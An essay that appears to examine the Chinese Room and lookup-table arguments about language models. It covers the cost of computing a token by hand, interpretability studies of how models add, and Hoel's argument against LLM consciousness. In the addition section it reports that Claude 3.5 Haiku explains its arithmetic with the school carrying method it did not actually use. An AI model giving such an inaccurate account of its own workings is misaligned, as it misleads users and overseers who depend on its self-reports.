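Nearly all the operator's time goes on multiplying rows by weights. If a row is 2, −1, 3 and the weights are 0.5, 1, 2, the operator multiplies each pair and adds the products: 1 − 1 + 6 = 6. That gives one number of a new row. Each weight costs one multiplication and roughly one addition, so a token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses. (Attention also involves comparisons with earlier tokens, but in a short conversation these add little.)

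A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 14 billion operations per token. An operator doing one operation a second, without sleep, would take about 440 years to process one token. The operator has to process the question as well as the answer, so a ten-token question with a twenty-token answer would take about 13,000 years.

Many models are much larger. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which it describes as having one trillion parameters, with about 32 billion active for each token. At each layer, a small calculation selects which groups of weights to use. The operator would need just over 2,000 years to produce one token.

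If a page holds 500 numbers, the smaller model fills 14 million pages and Kimi K2.5 fills 2 billion. Kimi K2.5 would need four million volumes of 500 pages, or about 120 kilometres of shelves if each volume is three centimetres thick. Both page counts fit Hofstadter and Dennett's guess of millions or even billions of pages.

This operator looks up Chinese characters at the start and writes them down at the end, which fits Searle's "squiggle squiggle" followed by "squoggle squoggle". In between, the operator does billions of multiplications that involve no Chinese characters. The operator still learns no Chinese, and nobody in the debate expects otherwise.

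### Why the weights can't be a list of conversations

A basic language model and a conversation table both use the whole conversation so far to determine the next token. They differ in how they get from the conversation to that token. Counting the weights and the table's entries shows that the weights can't simply be a stored copy of the table.

In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, the blogger julianrdcosta calculates the size of a look-up table for Pythia-12B, an open model with about 12 billion parameters. The model has a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens and can take in 2,048 at a time, so there are 50,688²⁰⁴⁸, or about 4 × 10⁹⁶³⁵, possible inputs of full length. Storing the model's output for each would take about 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes, while the model itself takes up about 40 gigabytes.

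Even for inputs of only three tokens, there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, more than 10,000 for each of the model's parameters. The parameters could not hold a table of these inputs, even with a single number per entry. Leaving out gibberish would only raise the input length at which the table becomes too large, as it does for any conversation table.

The count doesn't rule out all memorisation. A model may have stored particular passages word for word, and it may contain smaller tables that it uses while computing its output. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out.

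### How language models add

Even with every weight printed out, the operator wouldn't know what the multiplications achieve. Researchers are in much the same position and have to experiment on a model to discover how it does something as simple as adding two numbers. Addition is a useful test because Levesque's Summation Room offered a clear choice between a table of totals and a short procedure.

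In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the calculations inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported the work in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to ht0324's review of the paper, the model added numbers using learned rules of thumb and "lookup table" features instead of a standard algorithm. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers have linked to some property of the text. One feature becomes active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it makes answers that end in 5 more likely.

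For 36 + 59, this feature gives the last digit, 5, but leaves 85, 95 and 105 possible. Other features estimate roughly how large the answer is, and combining the two results gives 95. When someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the method taught in school, carrying the one. That explanation is presumably common in the text it learned from, but it isn't how the model got the answer, which shows that a system can give a fluent but wrong account of its own workings.

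*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, a 2024 paper, had already found a similar division of labour, in which some parts of a layer mainly estimate the size of the answer and others work out properties such as whether it is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a generalised helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. A number's height on the helix depends on its size, and numbers with the same last digit can have the same angle. They propose that the models add by a "Clock" algorithm, which combines angles much as we work out that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

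Other researchers describe less tidy mechanisms. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports an earlier proposal that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which single neurons respond to simple conditions such as the result being divisible by 5. The paper itself finds that models process numbers digit by digit in simple arithmetic. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified account of arithmetic in language models an open problem. Different models may well add in different ways.

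The most detailed recent account explains mistakes as well as successes. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 10,000 problems with three ten-digit numbers each. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to allow for a carry before it has written the digits that the carry comes from. Wen and colleagues think it does this by estimating

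Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, the carry is 1, and the first digit of the answer is 6. The total is 651.

On this account, the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy. If the true value is 0.98 and the estimate is 1.01, the model carries 1 instead of 0, and the digit comes out one too high. Off-by-one errors are common in language models, and Wen and colleagues found that they cluster where Φ is close to a whole number. They read the quantities from the model's activity with probes, small programs trained to detect a particular value. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the probes alone aren't conclusive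 evidence. But Wen and colleagues could also use the detected values to catch and correct wrong answers, and the errors occur where their account predicts.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, had more control because they trained a small network themselves. They taught it to add six-digit numbers, worked out its algorithm, copied its weights into a larger network, and trained that one mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied addition circuits for subtraction too. A list of sums would have been little help with subtraction, because the answers are different.

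The models in these studies seem closest to Levesque's Book C, whose operator repeatedly consults a table of partial results and keeps track of the carries, which Levesque counted as adding. They don't contain his giant table or, as far as anyone can tell, his pamphlet. A critic who says that language models "only look things up" is right about some of the parts, but those parts feed into a calculation that produces answers nobody stored.

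### Hoel's substitutions

Look-up tables have also returned to the debate in an argument about consciousness. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, doesn't claim that language models contain tables. Hoel, a neuroscientist, relies on the fact that tables could replace them:

1. Scientists test a theory of consciousness by comparing what it predicts from a system's inner workings with what they infer from the system's reports and behaviour.
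2. For any language model, there is a possible look-up table with the same replies. Between the two is a very wide neural network with only one layer of units between input and output, which can match the replies as closely as anyone likes.
3. Suppose a theory says that the model is conscious and the table isn't. If someone swaps one for the other, the theory's prediction changes but the replies don't. Hoel counts the theory as false before anyone has run an experiment.
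4. Suppose instead that the theory gives the same verdict on both. It then depends only on the replies, which are also the evidence for testing it, so it can never turn out to be wrong. Hoel calls such a theory trivial.
5. So no theory that is both testable and informative implies that language models are conscious. If the true theory of consciousness is testable and informative, they aren't.

In *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious* (The Intrinsic Perspective), Hoel calls a theory trivial if it bases its predictions on what appears in the chat window.

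julianrdcosta illustrates the dilemma with two chips that multiply single digits. One stores all 100 products, and the other shifts and adds. Both give 56 for 7 × 8. A theory that credits the second chip with a richer inner process treats the chips differently although their answers never differ, while a theory that looks only at the answers has nothing to say about either chip's workings.

Hoel also argues against the view that compactness matters to consciousness. A network with one unit for every possible input is a look-up table in another form, and narrower networks can give the same replies with fewer units. Since compactness can change while the replies stay the same, he thinks a theory based on it fails at the third step. If he is right, compactness can't be what makes a system conscious, though it can still be evidence of what is going on inside.

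julianrdcosta objects that the argument depends on a table nobody can build. Without a real table there are no observations of its behaviour, so there is nothing to hold fixed when we swap it in. An unsigned reply under the post, apparently from Hoel, answers that a theory's defenders can't dismiss a clear counterexample because it would cost too much to build. It adds that the table is only the last link in a chain of substitutes, and that the other links would do just as well.

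The reply is right that a possible case can refute a general theory. But an imaginary table's answers refute a theory only if they are evidence that the table is conscious, and the theory's defender can deny that. We normally treat "I'm in pain" as evidence because of what we assume about the speaker. Someone who learns that the words came from a stored list has good reason to discount them. Hoel wants inferences from behaviour to be independent of any theory, so he would object that this argument relies on a view about which mechanisms matter. It does, but it is hard to see how anyone could judge how strong a report is as evidence without one.

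jackmastermind, in *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, makes a similar point about water. Imagine medieval scientists who agree to count anything that looks like water as water. Someone then makes pure ethanol, which looks like water, and they declare that water can't be made of hydrogen and oxygen in the usual way. Their mistake was to choose such a poor test. jackmastermind accepts that Hoel's conclusion follows from his premises, but rejects the premise that something is conscious only if a testable theory says so. By that standard, we might have to say that computers don't compute, since no experiment distinguishes real computation from the appearance of it. An earlier post by the same writer, jacktlab's *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, argues that the proof also assumes the falsity of two established positions, that consciousness is an illusion and that a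 non-physical mind acts on the body.

Researchers could also look for evidence beyond ordinary replies. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) points out that they can change a network's intermediate states and see what follows, whereas a table that copies the network's replies has no corresponding states to change. In a companion argument, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) counts a table as equivalent to a network only if the table physically realises the same mechanism. Experiments that change intermediate states can distinguish the network from the table, but they can't show which mechanism, if either, is conscious.

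Hoel has to explain why his argument doesn't prove that people aren't conscious. He says people learn continually, so the same question may get a different answer tomorrow, and a fixed table can't imitate that. One could give the table a record of everything that has happened so far, but Hoel says the record then becomes part of the input, so the table is no longer a fair substitute. He says the same about language models, which receive the whole conversation again at every step.

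This seems to depend on what we count as part of the machine. If the record is inside it, someone outside types only the latest question and may get a different answer each time they ask it, as with a person. Hoel could say that such a machine learns by changing its memory. But then a language model stored in the same box as its conversation would learn too, at least in that minimal sense.

Hoel has since put less weight on the proof. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) concedes that adding even a minimal kind of learning to a model would invalidate the proof. He proposes that engineers make AI systems more like look-up tables, because he thinks almost no plausible theory could imply that a table is conscious. He notes that a network of small tables isn't equivalent to one big table. This caveat also applies to the table-like features that Anthropic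 found.

Searle would welcome Hoel's conclusion but not his method. Searle never thought good answers were the test of a mind, so he didn't need to show that something else could give the same answers.

### Whether someone has built the room

Searle's defenders see a language model as a working Chinese Room. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) describes such models as manipulating symbols and applying rules, with knowledge that comes from outside rather than growing out of experience. In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) uses his own thought experiment to reach a similar conclusion. He argues that an "inherent ambiguity barrier" stops the models from connecting words with definite concepts, however fluent their conversation.

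The linguist Emily Bender offers a thought experiment closer to how language models learn. As *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) describes it, a person who knows no Thai, not even the alphabet, is shut in a library full of Thai books. With unlimited time, this person might find enough patterns to give suitable answers but would never understand Thai. Like a model in training, the person has to discover the rules, which Searle's operator is given. If the case is convincing, discovering the rules doesn't produce understanding any more than following them does.

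The way models learn also makes their conversation weaker evidence of understanding. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) observes that when an animal behaves as if it is in pain, we don't suppose it learned to do so by imitating creatures in pain. But a language model learned to talk by imitating people who understood what they were saying, so we should expect it to sound as if it understands whether or not it does. The paper concludes that we have to examine the model's internal computation.

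Critics of Searle think his story left out what researchers find inside language models. In a 2026 conversation with Yascha Mounk, the writer Robert Wright says that a model in training receives only "gibberish symbols" and has to predict more of them. Nobody supplies the meanings of the words, he says, yet a representation of those meanings forms in the model's weights. He compares training to evolution because both keep the changes that work, although training picks its changes less randomly.

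If Wright is correct, the model differs from a table that a team of Chinese speakers wrote. The people who wrote the training text understood it, but none of them chose the model's replies or wrote its rules. Choi puts the intelligence in the rule book and says this isn't the systems reply. On his view, the room as a whole needn't know anything, because the book contains the method that extends to new questions.

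Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, treats neural networks as empirical evidence against Searle. In 1984 Searle contrasted the enormous calculation a computer would need to recognise a face with the single glance a person needs. Neural networks now recognise faces on ordinary computers, and Havlík concludes that a suitable program can have abilities that Searle thought were biological. This is a fair criticism of Searle's claim about faces, but the Chinese Room argument already allows for perfect answers, so better performance can't refute it.

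Havlík also argues that even mechanical symbol-shuffling requires a system to identify each symbol and its place in a sequence, which he calls minimal semantic content. Searle would call this recognising shapes, because an operator can tell two characters apart without knowing anything about what either means.

The studies of addition give critics better evidence. Nobody put the helix or the carry estimate into the training text for the models to copy. Kantamneni and Tegmark also report that the helix helps cause the model's answers, so it isn't a pattern that an onlooker has read into the numbers. This is close to what Hofstadter and Dennett asked for when they ruled out finding a concerto in the bubbles of a fizzy drink.

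A description of a language model can be true and still leave out how the model works. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* calls a language model similar in essence to a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the present state. In its simplest form, a Markov chain for text is a small table that lists which words tend to follow which. A language model fits the definition if its "state" is everything it can currently take in, but Pythia-12B would then have more than 10⁹⁶³⁵ states, and the description wouldn't explain how the model calculates what comes next. The description "It just predicts the next word" states the model's task but also omits how the model does it.

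Searle's defenders can accept all these findings and still say that the helix is a more elaborate arrangement of symbols, which represents numbers to the researchers and not to the model. Numbers are also an unusually favourable case for Searle's critics. Much of what there is to know about 7 is how it relates to other numbers, and a structure inside the model could reproduce those relations. But Harbin is a city, and knowing what its name refers to seems to take more than relations among words. Even if researchers found a pattern for Harbin inside a model, Searle would ask what connects that pattern to the city.
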